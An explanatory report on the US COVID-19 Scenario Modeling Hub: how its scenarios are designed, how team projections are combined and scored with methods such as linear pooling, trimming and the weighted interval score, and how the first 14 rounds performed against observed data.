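# COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hubs: How Multi-Model Projections Performed and Why Models Had to Be Rebuilt

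## What a scenario modeling hub does

A scenario modeling hub is a standing collaboration in which independent research teams project the course of an epidemic under the same stated assumptions. A coordinating group combines their projections into one probability distribution, called the ensemble. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub started in December 2020 and has run 19 rounds so far. In each round, the hub sets out a handful of scenarios, teams submit projections for each, and the combined result goes to public health agencies and usually onto a public website.

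Health agencies often have to make decisions months before seeing the consequences. In the summer of 2022, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines, had to consider whether autumn boosters should go to people over 50 or to all adults. Hospitals plan staff and beds over similar periods, and governments need estimates three to six months ahead for their budgets. But according to the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub's *A Note on Scenario Modeling Hub Round 18* (2024), forecasting emerging infections more than three to four weeks ahead is difficult even with the best models, because policy, behavior, new control measures and chance can all change the course of an epidemic.

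### Projections and forecasts

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, with all uncertainty included. A scenario projection is a statement of what would happen if specified assumptions held. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, put the difference in terms of probability: forecasts are unconditional and projections are conditional, and the people who make projections do not usually estimate how likely the conditions are. The two fit together in one line:

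P(outcome) = Σ P(outcome | scenario) × P(scenario)

A forecaster estimates the overall probability of an outcome, while a scenario hub estimates its probability under each scenario without assigning probabilities to the scenarios themselves. If the scenarios covered all the important uncertainties and someone gave them sound weights, the weighted sum of the hub's estimates would be a forecast. Runge and colleagues list producing such a forecast as one legitimate purpose for a set of scenarios, though none of the hub's first 17 rounds had that purpose.

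Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, see no sharp distinction between forecasts and scenario projections. Every forecast rests on some assumption about how people will behave. The two approaches differ in whether modelers include their uncertainty about that assumption in a single result or split it into separate scenarios.

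Scenario projections are conditional, so if deaths are twice the projected number, the models may have been poor or the scenario may not have come true. A fair test has to judge the assumptions and the models separately. Otherwise, a hub could always blame the scenario for its errors, and no one could hold it to account.

### Parameters and structure

Most of the hub's models are compartmental. A compartmental model divides a population into groups by health state and specifies how fast people move between them. The textbook version has four groups: susceptible (S), exposed but not yet infectious (E), infectious (I) and recovered (R). With N for the whole population, the equations are:

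```
dS/dt = −β S I / N
dE/dt =  β S I / N − σ E
dI/dt =  σ E − γ I
dR/dt =  γ I
```

Each line gives the daily change in one group. The transmission rate β is the number of people an infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, and multiplying by S/N lowers that number as the susceptible share falls. People spend an average of 1/σ days in E and are infectious for an average of 1/γ days. Dividing β by γ gives the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the number of people one case infects in a fully susceptible population. Infections grow while S/N is above 1/R0.

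Suppose β is 0.5 and the infectious period is four days. Then R0 is 2, and the wave grows until half the population remains susceptible. If a new variant is 50% more transmissible, β becomes 0.75, R0 becomes 3, and the wave grows until only a third remains susceptible. This wave is bigger and faster, but only the value of β in the equations has changed.

Other changes are out of reach of any parameter value. In these four equations nobody leaves R. Each person can catch the disease at most once, the susceptible group can only shrink, and infections eventually fall to zero whatever β is. To represent immunity that fades, a modeler has to add a flow from R back to S, at a rate ω:

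```
dS/dt = −β S I / N + ω R
dR/dt =  γ I − ω R
```

Adding this flow changes the model's structure, meaning the states, groups and flows it contains. It also changes the model's behavior qualitatively. With R0 at 2, two days in E and immunity lasting 210 days on average, infection persists indefinitely and settles at a level where about 0.9% of the population is infectious at any moment. ω can be adjusted like any other parameter in the extended model, and setting it to zero gives back the original model, but the original has no parameter that can be adjusted to produce the flow.

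The model that CDC submits to the hub differs greatly from the textbook structure. The version for the 2026–27 season, described in CDC's *Scenario Modeling Methods*, has no recovered group. People who get over an infection immediately become susceptible again, starting in a high-immunity state and gradually moving toward a low-immunity one. Protection against the same variant starts at 100% and wanes to 40%, while protection against a variant with 20% immune escape starts at 80% and wanes to 32%. The model also splits the population by age, vaccination history and infecting variant. For its summer 2026 outlook, CDC changed a parameter by shortening the assumed infectious period from seven days to four. It then changed the model's structure by dividing the population into people at high and low risk of severe disease.

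The same distinction helps with distribution shift, a change in the process that generates the data, so that relationships learned from the past no longer hold. A β estimated from a spring in which one variant dominated reflects that variant and that spring. If a more transmissible variant takes over, the old β is wrong, but a new value can fix the model. If the variant instead infects people who had recovered, the four-equation model has no flow to represent those infections. Refitting may even hide this problem for a while, because a higher β can mimic the extra cases. The model will then run out of susceptible people too quickly and project that the wave will end sooner than it does.

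Scenario work therefore requires structural consistency, meaning that a model's states and flows can represent every scenario's assumptions and do so in the same way across scenarios. A model with no route to reinfection cannot meet this requirement in a round about immune escape. A less obvious problem arises when a modeler runs one scenario on the old equations and another on extended ones, because the difference between the results then reflects both the assumption and the change in equations. Models within one round can also differ in what they can represent. In the summer of 2022, when the Omicron subvariants BA.4 and BA.5 were spreading, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub's *A Note on Scenario Modeling Hub Round 14* (2022) warned that not all of the models included them.

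Consistent scenarios can still start from different points. Runge and colleagues observe that an assumption about waning immunity applies to the past as well as the future, so if immunity fades fast, more people are already susceptible today. A team may therefore have to refit its model to the same history for each scenario and begin each projection with a different mix of immune and susceptible people.

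### One round, from question to release

A round begins with a question, usually from a public health agency. CDC staff join the hub's weekly calls and help design the scenarios. Runge and colleagues judge that a specific partner (CDC, its vaccine committee or the White House) was the main motivation for 6 of the first 17 rounds, while the other 11 were for federal, state and local agencies in general.

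The coordinators then turn the question into scenarios, typically four of them in a two-by-two table. Round 9, in September 2021, is a clean example. The vaccine committee was considering whether to recommend vaccination for children aged 5 to 11, and nobody knew whether a worse variant would appear that winter. Borchering, Mullany and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of SARS-CoV-2 vaccination of children*, give the four combinations:

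| | No new variant | Variant 50% more transmissible, from November 15 |
|---|---|---|
| **No vaccination of ages 5–11** | Neither change | Variant only |
| **Vaccination of ages 5–11 from November 1** | Vaccination only | Both changes |

Comparing the rows gives the benefit of vaccinating children, and comparing that benefit across the columns shows whether it holds in a worse winter. Runge and colleagues call the row factor a decision axis, because someone controls it, and the column factor an uncertainty axis. A design that crosses the two is a "value of information" design, since it tests whether learning more about the uncertainty would change the choice of action. They consider it the most important design for decision makers. Six of the first 17 rounds used it, and the uncertainty did not reverse the ranking of the interventions in any of them. They see this as a relief for decision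 makers, but also as a reason to ask whether the hub had picked the uncertainties that mattered.

Of the other 11 rounds, three crossed two decisions and eight crossed two uncertainties. Most of those eight were meant to provide situational awareness, a sense of what might be coming. One was a sensitivity analysis, which tests how much each unknown affects the result, and one was horizon scanning, which explores plausible extremes. These labels came afterwards and were hard to assign. Runge and colleagues treat vaccination and social distancing as decisions in Rounds 1 to 4 but as uncertainties in Round 5, because by May 2021 agencies seemed resigned to whatever individuals chose to do. For a hospital administrator, they were arguably uncertainties in the earlier rounds too.

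Four scenarios can cover only a few unknowns. For Round 11, on Omicron, the designers wanted to vary severity, transmissibility and immune escape, which would have required eight scenarios. They instead paired high transmissibility with low escape and low transmissibility with high escape, which kept the number to four. More scenarios would have meant more computing, slower results and probably fewer participating teams. Even with only four, the designers took between 3 and 86 days to settle a round's design, with a median of about a month.

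Once the specifications are final, the hub publishes them on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data, and invites any team to submit projections. The Scenario Modeling Hub describes its gatekeeping as minimal. A team must provide estimates with uncertainty bounds at the required scales, a short description of its model, and answers to some questions about the model's design.

The hub sets the values on the scenario axes, the outcomes to project, the projection period and the data used as ground truth. It also gives guidance on influential factors outside the axes, such as vaccine efficacy and often the bounds on waning. Teams decide much of the rest, including how to structure and fit their models. In the early rounds, the hub set national vaccine uptake month by month, and each team decided how to distribute it among the states. In Round 7, on the Delta variant, the hub specified how well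 vaccines protected against symptomatic illness, while each team made its own assumptions about protection against infection, onward transmission and severe outcomes (Truelove et al., 2022, *Projected resurgence of COVID-19 in the United States in July—December 2021*).

This freedom is deliberate, because teams that shared every assumption would appear to agree more than they do, and the ensemble would lose the range of views that justifies using several models. But the freedom also makes the results harder to interpret. Runge and colleagues note that the models often differed widely in how much uncertainty they projected, which suggests that each included a different set of unknowns. They leave open whether that is a problem or a strength.

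Each team independently fits its model to past data and submits its projections as 23 quantiles for every week, place, outcome and scenario. The quantiles run from the 1st percentile to the 99th and give a median with 11 intervals around it. For a 26-week round covering 50 states and the nation, with three outcomes and four scenarios, each team submits about 366,000 numbers. Quantiles describe each week separately, so if half of a model's simulated epidemics peak in December and half in January, the weekly medians can show one low, broad hump that resembles neither. In later rounds, the hub therefore also asked teams for a sample of 100 complete trajectories.

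The hub then runs quality checks and holds a group discussion. Loo, Howerton and colleagues (2023), in *The US COVID-19 and Influenza Scenario Modeling Hubs*, liken this stage to a modified Delphi process, a method for pooling expert judgment in which people answer alone, discuss their answers and may then revise them. Teams submit their projections before seeing anyone else's, so the most vocal participants can't sway the first answers. The discussion exposes cases where teams disagree because they read the same scenario differently, not because they hold different views of the epidemic.

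The coordinators then combine the models, in most rounds with a linear opinion pool, which averages the models' probabilities. They send a report to health agencies and post the projections online. By default, the website shows the projection intervals without the median, so visitors have to change the display to see it. Howerton and colleagues found that publication took five weeks on average after the scenarios were final, with a range of two to ten. That is quick for a dozen institutions working together but slow when a new variant is spreading, as when Omicron made Round 10 outdated before its release.

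### Who takes part

Thirteen models contributed to the first 16 rounds, with between four and nine in any one round. Howerton and colleagues classify most of them as mechanistic compartmental models, which are larger versions of the equations above. Two were agent-based, meaning they simulate individual people who meet and infect one another rather than flows between groups. One was semi-mechanistic, a hybrid that represents transmission only in part. Some teams fitted their models county by county and others state by state. Many models had age groups, but those without them could only approximate a scenario about vaccinating children.

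Purely statistical models, which extrapolate patterns in data without representing transmission, are used mainly in forecasting hubs. A curve fitted to recent hospital admissions does not represent childhood vaccination or waning immunity, so a modeler cannot adjust either one to fit a scenario. According to Loo and colleagues, eight of the scenario hub's COVID-19 teams also contributed regularly to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions one to four weeks ahead.

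### History and current status

The hub grew out of frustration with how COVID-19 was modeled in the first months of the pandemic. Many groups studied different interventions under different assumptions, and governments decided on lockdowns without collective evidence from models. In April 2020, the Forecast Hub began coordinating short-term predictions. A month later, a project called Multiple Models for Outbreak Decision Support began using 17 models to project the effects of the same reopening strategies over six months, which showed that longer joint projections were feasible. The scenario hub opened with five teams that December, when vaccines were about to arrive. Loo and colleagues report that many of the teams, and the coordinators, initially worked without funding. CDC later became the largest funder.

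The same group launched an influenza hub in August 2022 and later added respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). In *Scenario Modeling Hub*, Lessler and Viboud (2024) count 25 operational rounds across COVID-19, influenza and RSV. A European hub opened in March 2022 with infrastructure and methods based on the American one (*Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs*).

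Several of these groups later built shared software called the hubverse. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. An administrator writes configuration files that define the outcomes, horizons and formats for a round. The software checks each submission against those files, so every team's output has the same structure and standard tools can combine, plot and score it. The COVID-19 scenario hub was the first hub to use the system, in Round 17 in 2023, and nearly two dozen hubs had adopted it by late 2025.

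The hub has run COVID-19 rounds less often since the emergency, with 16 in its first two years and three after that. *Assessing the Impact of Timing and Coverage of United States COVID-19 Vaccination* (Nande, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest, Round 19, in which eight teams projected April 2025 to April 2026 under five scenarios about vaccine recommendations and timing. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a Round 20. Scenario modeling continues, however. The hub has opened a separate series of research rounds, and the European hub lists a completed RSV round for the 2025–26 season in ECDC's *RSV Round 1 (2025/26)*. CDC uses its own scenario model for seasonal outlooks and, as recently as September 2026, described it as one that it submits to the hub.

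## How a hub combines and scores projections

The method a hub uses to combine its teams' projections can greatly change the result. A forecasting hub can test several methods against the data and keep the one that did best, but a scenario hub has less evidence for comparing methods because its scenarios never come true exactly and some never come true at all. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) therefore argue in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* that a hub should choose its method based on a hypothesis about why the models disagree.

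### Averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles

Suppose four models project weekly hospital admissions at the peak of a wave. Each spreads its probability evenly over a range: model A over 10,000–20,000, B over 20,000–30,000, C over 30,000–40,000 and D over 60,000–70,000.

The linear opinion pool averages probabilities. Take any number of admissions x, find the probability that each model gives to a peak at or below x, and average:

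```
F_pool(x) = w1 F1(x) + w2 F2(x) + ... + wN FN(x)
```

F1(x) is the first model's cumulative probability at x, and the weights w add up to one. The hub weights all models equally. At x = 30, the cumulative probability is 1 for A and B and 0 for C and D, so the pooled value is 0.5. Repeating this at every x produces a distribution with a quarter of its probability in each model's range. A 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, which here is a tenth of the probability in A's range and a tenth of that in D's, so the interval runs from 11 to 69.

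Vincent averaging works on values instead. Take a probability θ, find the value that each model puts at that quantile, and average the values:

```
Q_vincent(θ) = w1 Q1(θ) + w2 Q2(θ) + ... + wN QN(θ)
```

A hub can also use the median of the models' values instead of their mean. At the 2.5% quantile, the four values are 10.25, 20.25, 30.25 and 60.25, so the median is 25.25, halfway between the middle two. At the 97.5% quantile, the median is 34.75. Using the mean would give a higher interval, from 30.25 to 39.75, because D's high values raise the mean more than the median.

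The pool and the median of quantiles both have a median of 30,000 admissions, so anyone looking only at the central estimate would see no difference between them. But the pool's 95% interval is six times as wide. The extra width comes from the disagreement between the models, as the formula for the pool's variance shows:

```
variance of pool = average of the models' variances
                 + variance of the models' means
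```

In the example, the first term is 8.3 and the second is 350, so disagreement between the models accounts for about 98% of the total variance. Taking the mean of the models' quantiles instead gives a variance of 8.3, the same as each of the four models has on its own.

The hub's actual calculation needs an extra step because teams submit quantiles rather than a complete curve. In their evaluation of the hub, Howerton and colleagues drew straight lines between the quantiles and assumed no probability below a model's 1st percentile or above its 99th. The pool therefore contains no values beyond the outermost quantiles the teams submitted.

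### Why the models disagree

Averaging probabilities makes sense if the models are competing descriptions of the epidemic, any of which could be right, because their disagreement is then part of the uncertainty and belongs in the result. If the models are instead noisy estimates of one true distribution, like repeated measurements of the same length, their disagreement is error that should cancel out, so it makes sense to average quantiles.

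Howerton and colleagues tested both ideas on simulated outbreaks in a population of 1,000, using four models with different transmission rates. In one version, immunity was permanent in two models and waned after 26 weeks on average in the other two. With permanent immunity, a year's cases cannot exceed 1,000. With waning, the outbreak either died out after one wave, at 500 to 1,000 cases, or persisted and reached 1,500 to 2,000. The linear pool kept both possibilities. Vincent averaging shifted the higher cluster to between 1,000 and 1,500 cases, in the gap between the two projected outcomes. The linear pool scored better on 84% of the simulated observations.

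For peak size, by contrast, Vincent averaging did slightly better. It was the better method for 54% of observations, and for 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the four models' rates. The largest wave came first, before much immunity had waned, so the models differed mainly in their transmission rates. The best method can therefore depend on the outcome being projected, even when the models stay the same.

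In theory, a linear pool will also be too wide if the individual models are already well calibrated, unless their distributions are identical. Pooling is therefore more useful when individual models are overconfident, as they seem to be in long-range epidemic projections. *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, a 17-model study of reopening strategies, found that the middle 50% of a single model's distribution was usually less than half as wide as that of the combined distribution. Differences between the models were at least as large as the spread within any one of them.

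That extra spread can matter for a decision. In one county with 200 hospital beds, the study's median peak was about the same whether the county stayed closed or had a two-week intervention, but the chance of running out of beds was 11% if it stayed closed and 34% with the intervention.

Real influenza forecasts also give some support to pooling. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, combined forecasts from CDC's influenza challenge for the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons. The linear pool's 95% intervals contained 96% of the observations, against 81% for the median of quantiles and 78% for the mean of quantiles. But its 50% intervals contained 57%, which suggests they were too wide. The pool had the best overall score of these ensembles, largely because of the second season, when influenza had unusual timing and a large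 peak. The quantile methods did better in the milder season. Preserving disagreement between models helps most when something unusual happens, which is common over the long horizons of a scenario hub.

### Trimming

The linear pool is sensitive to outliers because one extreme model out of four puts a quarter of the pool's probability on extreme values. To limit this, the trimmed pool drops the highest and lowest cumulative probabilities at each value and averages the rest. At x = 35 in the example, the four probabilities are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. Dropping one of the 1s and the 0 leaves an average of 0.75. Repeating this at every value gives a uniform distribution from 20 to 40, with a 95% interval of 20.5 to 39.5.

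Here trimming removes models A and D completely, because one lies entirely below the others and one entirely above. When distributions overlap, trimming can remove a model at one value and keep it at another. Howerton and colleagues illustrate this with five bell-shaped projections. Four are narrow and centered on 100, 110, 120 and 130 cases, and the fifth is much wider and centered on 140. Trimming drops the wide projection at 130 cases but keeps it at 100, where it gives a higher probability of 100 cases or fewer than the narrow projection centered on 130 does.

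In a simulation with an outlying fifth model added, the trimmed pool predicted peak cases better than the untrimmed pool for 69% of observations. But an outlier may be a coding mistake or a correct minority view, and trimming discards either one. Trimming also loses a larger share of the information when there are few models. Dropping two of nine probabilities discards 22% of the information at each value, while dropping two of four discards half.

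The hub first used the median of quantiles, a method it took from the Forecast Hub. One drawback appeared in Round 4, when some ensemble curves had a sudden break. *Modeling of Future COVID-19 Cases, Hospitalizations, and Deaths, by Vaccination Rates* (Borchering, Viboud and colleagues, 2021) explains that this happened because two of the six models projected a resurgence in late summer. The median of six values lies between the third and fourth, so two models that project a resurgence can shift the median but cannot make it reproduce that resurgence.

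According to Loo and colleagues, the hub switched to a linear pool because no single model was likely to capture all the uncertainties, which grow as projections reach further ahead. It chose the trimmed version to keep outliers from making the intervals too wide. The hub's own accounts give different dates for the switch. Howerton and colleagues place it in Round 4, while Loo and colleagues place it in Round 5. Round 5 is better supported for the released projections, because the published Round 4 results used the median of quantiles.

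The coordinators choose the main ensemble for each round and tend to prefer the untrimmed pool when uncertainty is especially high or there are few models. They featured it in Rounds 13 to 16, which involved hypothetical variants, and returned to the trimmed pool in Round 17. The hub still used the trimmed pool in *Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025*. The evaluation uses the trimmed pool as "the ensemble" for every round, so its scores are not always for the projections that agencies saw at the time.

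### Coverage and the interval score

Coverage is the share of observations that fall inside a projection interval. For N observations y, each with a 95% interval from l to u:

```
coverage = (number of cases with l ≤ y ≤ u) / N
```

If coverage is well below 95%, the intervals are too narrow, in the wrong place, or both. High coverage alone does not make a projection useful, because an interval from zero to the whole US population would contain every observation. A good projection has the narrowest intervals that still contain about the right share of outcomes.

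The interval score puts width and misses into one number. For an interval meant to contain a share 1 − α of outcomes, so that α is 0.05 for a 95% interval, the formula is:

```
IS = (u − l)
   + (2/α) × (l − y)   if y is below l
   + (2/α) × (y − u)   if y is above u
```

Lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, 2/α is 40, so missing the outcome by one admission adds as much to the score as 40 admissions of extra width. Raising the upper end of the interval by one admission always adds one point for width, but it removes 40 points of penalty if the outcome lies further up. These effects balance on average when the chance of such an outcome is one in 40, or 2.5%, which is the probability that should lie above a 95% interval. A team therefore gets its best expected score by reporting the interval it believes in. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

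Here are the interval scores for the three ensembles if the peak turns out to be 33,000 or 50,000 admissions:

| Ensemble | 95% interval (thousands) | Score if the peak is 33 | Score if the peak is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrimmed pool | 11 to 69 | 58 | 58 |
| Trimmed pool | 20.5 to 39.5 | 19 | 439 |
| Median of quantiles | 25.25 to 34.75 | 9.5 | 619.5 |

If the outcome is 33, the median of quantiles scores much better, because the untrimmed pool is penalized for its wider interval. If the outcome is 50, it falls 15.25 outside the median of quantiles' interval, which adds a penalty of 610 points. The models disagreed too widely to justify such a narrow interval, but the method of combining them did not reflect that disagreement. If 33 and 50 were the only possible outcomes, the untrimmed pool would have a better average score than the median of quantiles whenever the chance of 50 was above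 about 8%.

The untrimmed pool's result here is also partly luck. No model gave any probability to a peak of 50. The pool's interval contains 50 only because it spans the gap between C and D, and the interval score ignores how probability is distributed within the interval.

### The weighted interval score

A 95% interval is only one part of a projection. The weighted interval score, or WIS, combines the median m with K intervals of different widths. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, give the formula:

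```
WIS = 1/(K + 1/2) × [ (1/2) × |y − m| + Σ (α_k/2) × IS_k ]
```

IS_k is the interval score for the k-th interval, and α_k is the share of outcomes meant to fall outside it. K, the number of intervals, is 11 for the hub's projections. The weight α_k/2 cancels the penalty factor 2/α_k, so an outcome outside an interval is penalized by its distance from the nearest end of that interval. The same weight means that the width of a 95% interval counts at 2.5% of its size. The score is in the same units as the data. If a model gives only a median, WIS is the absolute error.

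For the four-model example, the untrimmed pool, the trimmed pool and the median of quantiles have WIS values of about 4.1, 1.9 and 1.5 if the peak is 33, and about 10.9, 15.9 and 18.0 if it is 50. The order is the same as before, but the gaps are much smaller, and the untrimmed pool now beats the median of quantiles on average only if the chance of a peak of 50 exceeds about 27%. The penalty for false agreement therefore depends on the score. The 95% interval score suits a user who worries mainly about extremes, while WIS measures the projection as a whole.

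WIS also gives a near miss a better score than a distant one. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of hospital beds, one with a mean of 60 and a wide spread and one with a mean of 80 and a narrower spread, when the true number is 190. The logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the exact outcome, slightly favors the wider forecast. WIS favors the forecast with the higher mean, by 87.8 to 103.9 (lower is better). A planner preparing for the 95th percentile would have had 128 beds with that forecast and 118 with the other. Bracher and colleagues think this makes WIS reasonable for planning, but they accept that the logarithmic score may be better where a single bad miss would do serious harm. WIS is also more practical because the logarithmic score can't be calculated from quantiles alone. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasting from wastewater data, describes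 WIS as the field's de facto standard.

Because WIS is in units of cases, admissions or deaths, New York will usually have larger scores than Vermont, and a large wave will produce larger scores than a quiet month. In the evaluation, Howerton and colleagues handled this in two ways. One was to divide each score by the standard deviation of the scores for the same week, place, outcome and round. The other was relative WIS, which compares model i with every model j on the projections they have in common:

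```
relative WIS of i = [ product over all j of WIS(i)/WIS(j) ]^(1/N)
```

If three models have average scores of 2, 4 and 8 on the same projections, their relative scores are 0.5, 1 and 2, which are the average scores divided by their geometric mean of 4. A relative score below 1 means the model did better than average. The comparison uses only shared projections because teams skip rounds, and a model that took part only in quiet periods would otherwise look better than it was.

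Other studies use "relative WIS" for a different number. Shandross and colleagues define it as a model's score divided by the score of a simple baseline, so 1 means no better than the baseline. The hub's evaluation also uses a plain ratio when it compares just two models. Comparing figures across studies therefore requires checking what each score is relative to. None of these measures accounts for errors in the observations, such as unreported cases.

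### Waves that peak at different times

The hub combines projections one week at a time, which can hide a wave that every model projects. Suppose four models each project 40,000 admissions a week for one month and 5,000 a week otherwise. The wave comes in December in model A, January in B, February in C and March in D. In any week of those four months, three models project 5,000 admissions and one projects 40,000. The untrimmed pool therefore has a median of 5,000 and a 95% interval with an upper end of 40,000 in every week. A chart would show a flat line in a wide band, although all four models project a large wave.

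Trimming makes this worse. Each week it discards the one model projecting a wave, so the trimmed pool stays at 5,000 admissions throughout and shows no wave. The median of quantiles does the same. Real projections overlap more than these, but the effect was enough of a concern that Howerton and colleagues repeated their test of rising and falling trends with the 75th and 95th percentiles as well as the median.

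One remedy is to ask about the peak directly. Loo and colleagues report that the influenza hub added the size and timing of the peak as separate outcomes. Complete trajectories also help, because an analyst can find the highest week in each one before combining them. In the example, every trajectory peaks at 40,000, so the pooled estimate of the peak would also be 40,000. This benefit is lost if the hub turns the trajectories back into weekly distributions, as the COVID-19 hub did for the weekly results in *Potential impact of annual vaccination with reformulated COVID-19 vaccines*, the report on Round 17.

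### Mechanisms that every model lacks

Combining models cannot supply a mechanism that all of them lack. In one version of their simulation, Howerton and colleagues gave all four models permanent immunity to represent modelers who share the same ignorance. In a population of 1,000, every model then assigns a probability of 1 to a total of 1,000 cases or fewer, because no one can be infected twice. Averaging these probabilities, with or without trimming, still gives 1. Every model's quantiles are also at most 1,000, so any mean or median of them is too. If immunity actually wanes and the outbreak reaches 1,500 cases, all of these ensembles will have given that outcome a probability of 0.

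More models of the same kind would not help, and even one team with the right mechanism might not be enough for the trimmed pool. If only one model out of nine gives any probability to more than 1,000 cases, it has the lowest cumulative probability at every value above 1,000, so trimming removes it there. At least two teams would have to add waning immunity before the trimmed pool gave any probability to the actual outcome.

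## The evaluation of the US hub's first 14 public rounds

The evaluation by Howerton and colleagues is the main evidence on how well the hub's projections worked. It covers projections of weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths, nationally and by state, from the 14 rounds released between February 2021 and November 2022. They asked whether the scenarios matched what later happened and, where they did, whether the models' projections matched the data.

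### Whether the scenarios came true

On most axes, the hub set a low and a high assumption and hoped the true value would fall between them. Howerton and colleagues call this bracketing. For example, scenarios with final vaccine coverage of 70% and 80% bracket a true value of 76% but not one of 83%. Where a round specified coverage over time, they counted it as bracketed only if the true figure lay between the two curves in at least half of the projection weeks. For variants and waning immunity, they used published estimates as the true values.

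At two axes per round, the 14 rounds had 28 axes. Howerton and colleagues could check 19 of them against data, and the hub had bracketed 14:

| What the axis varied | Axes | Checked | Bracketed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine coverage | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| Transmissibility of known variants | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Severity of known variants | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Waning immunity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Restrictions and distancing | 3 | 0 | – |
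| Immune-escape variants after early Omicron | 4 | 0 | – |

The table has 26 axes because Rounds 1 and 9 each lacked a second axis with a range to bracket.

All five misses concerned vaccine coverage. Some assumptions were too low, such as both of Round 7's, and others were too high, such as both of Round 16's. The hub did better on the biology of new variants, but coverage was probably the harder test. CDC's records give a single figure for coverage, whereas published estimates of a variant's transmissibility vary, and Howerton and colleagues counted an axis as bracketed if its range contained most of the estimates. One study's estimate for Delta was above the hub's range.

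The half-of-all-weeks rule also affects which rounds pass. Round 1 failed because it bracketed coverage in only 8 of 26 weeks, but all 8 were among the 13 weeks before the Alpha variant took over. Round 3 passed with 14 of 26 weeks, but only 4 of those were among the 16 weeks before Delta took over. If the rule had counted only the weeks before a takeover, Round 1 would have passed and Round 3 would have failed, and the total would still have been 14.

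One reviewer pointed out in the *Peer Review File* (2023), published with the evaluation, that wide scenarios also make a high bracketing rate easier to achieve. A hub could bracket every possible value by assuming vaccination coverage of 0% and 100%, but the results would be useless for planning. Howerton and colleagues replied that Round 2's vaccination scenarios were the broadest and captured the observations, whereas Round 4's were closer together and missed them. Bracketing also does not guarantee good projections. Round 6 bracketed both of its axes, but its ensemble still missed the size and timing of the Delta wave.

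Unanticipated variants were a bigger problem than misjudged axes. In 7 of the 14 rounds, a variant that the scenarios did not include became dominant before the projection period ended. Six of these were Round 1 (Alpha), Rounds 2 to 5 (Delta) and Round 9 (Omicron). Howerton and colleagues report that unanticipated variants emerged a mean of 22 weeks and a median of 16 weeks into the projection period.

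Those averages describe how long the scenarios stayed valid across all 14 public rounds, including rounds that no unanticipated variant overtook, according to a figure caption quoted in the *Peer Review File*. A 52-week round that ran its full course would raise the average even though nothing had invalidated it. For five of the overtaken rounds, the evaluation lists takeovers after 13, 22, 16, 13 and 13 weeks, an average of about 15. Someone using a new round in 2021 could reasonably have expected three to five months before an unforeseen variant made it obsolete, if one came at all.

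### Choosing the weeks to score

To judge the models fairly, Howerton and colleagues wanted to score only projections whose assumptions had roughly come true. They selected these "plausible scenario-weeks" in two steps.

The evaluation first excluded every week after an unanticipated variant had passed 50% of infections nationally, which removed 79 of 400 projection weeks. The source of data on reported cases and deaths ended in March 2023, which removed another 29 weeks from the last four rounds and left 292.

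Then they picked the scenario closest to reality in each round. For vaccination, they chose the one whose assumed coverage was closest to actual coverage in the last valid week. For variants and waning, they chose the one closest to the published estimate, or to the average if there were several. When they could not check an axis, they treated both of its levels as plausible and weighted them equally. Seven rounds had one plausible scenario and seven had two. Because some weeks counted twice, the 292 weeks yielded 465 scenario-weeks, or 31% of those that could have been scored.

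The 50% threshold is a compromise, because a new variant affects an epidemic well before it causes half of all infections. Total infections can already be rising while the old variant declines. In those early weeks, the scenario is wrong but still counts as plausible, so the evaluation counts the resulting error as model error.

The selection is also weakest for the most recent rounds. Howerton and colleagues had no data to check the immune-escape assumptions in Rounds 13 to 16, but judged them consistent enough with events to keep every week. These rounds had long projection periods, so they supply about 140 of the 292 weeks used to evaluate the models under valid scenarios, even though half of their scenario design was never checked against data.

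One reviewer, Daniel Sledge, objected to setting aside periods when a new variant had upset the assumptions, and asked whether these were the moments that mattered most. Howerton and colleagues replied that 22 weeks was long enough to act on, and that the hub's best scores came in Rounds 11 and 12, which were about the arrival of Omicron. That reply is only partly convincing. The designers of those two rounds already had early data from South Africa, so the rounds show only that the hub could project a variant once it was known. Leaving out the weeks after a new variant took over is reasonable when judging the models, but it doesn't show how well the projections served a health department that was still using them in those weeks.

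### The ensemble and its members

Howerton and colleagues ranked the ensemble, a trimmed linear opinion pool, against the individual models for each round and outcome, which gave 42 comparisons. The ensemble had the best weighted interval score (WIS) in 19 of them, was first or second in 29, and was in the top three in 39. No individual model came first as often. The trimmed pool also scored better overall than the untrimmed pool and the median of quantiles.

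The ensemble ranked in the top three in 93% of comparisons. Each round had only four to nine models, which made the top three easier to reach. Ranked at random among them, the ensemble would have had roughly a 30% to 60% chance of a top-three place, depending on the round. At least one individual model beat it in 23 of the 42 comparisons, but a health agency would have needed to know in advance which model to choose.

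The ensemble was also much less overconfident than its members, as these results show:

| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% interval coverage, ensemble | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| 95% interval coverage, median individual model | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Ensemble WIS ÷ naive model's WIS | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Range across rounds | 0.14–3.33 | 0.19–1.69 | 0.07–1.46 |
| Ensemble WIS ÷ four-week forecasts' WIS | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |
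| Range across rounds | 0.34–5.79 | 0.40–2.85 | 0.92–3.55 |

A typical model's 95% interval contained the outcome less than half the time. For all three outcomes, pooling the models closed about 70% of the gap between a typical model's coverage and the 95% target.

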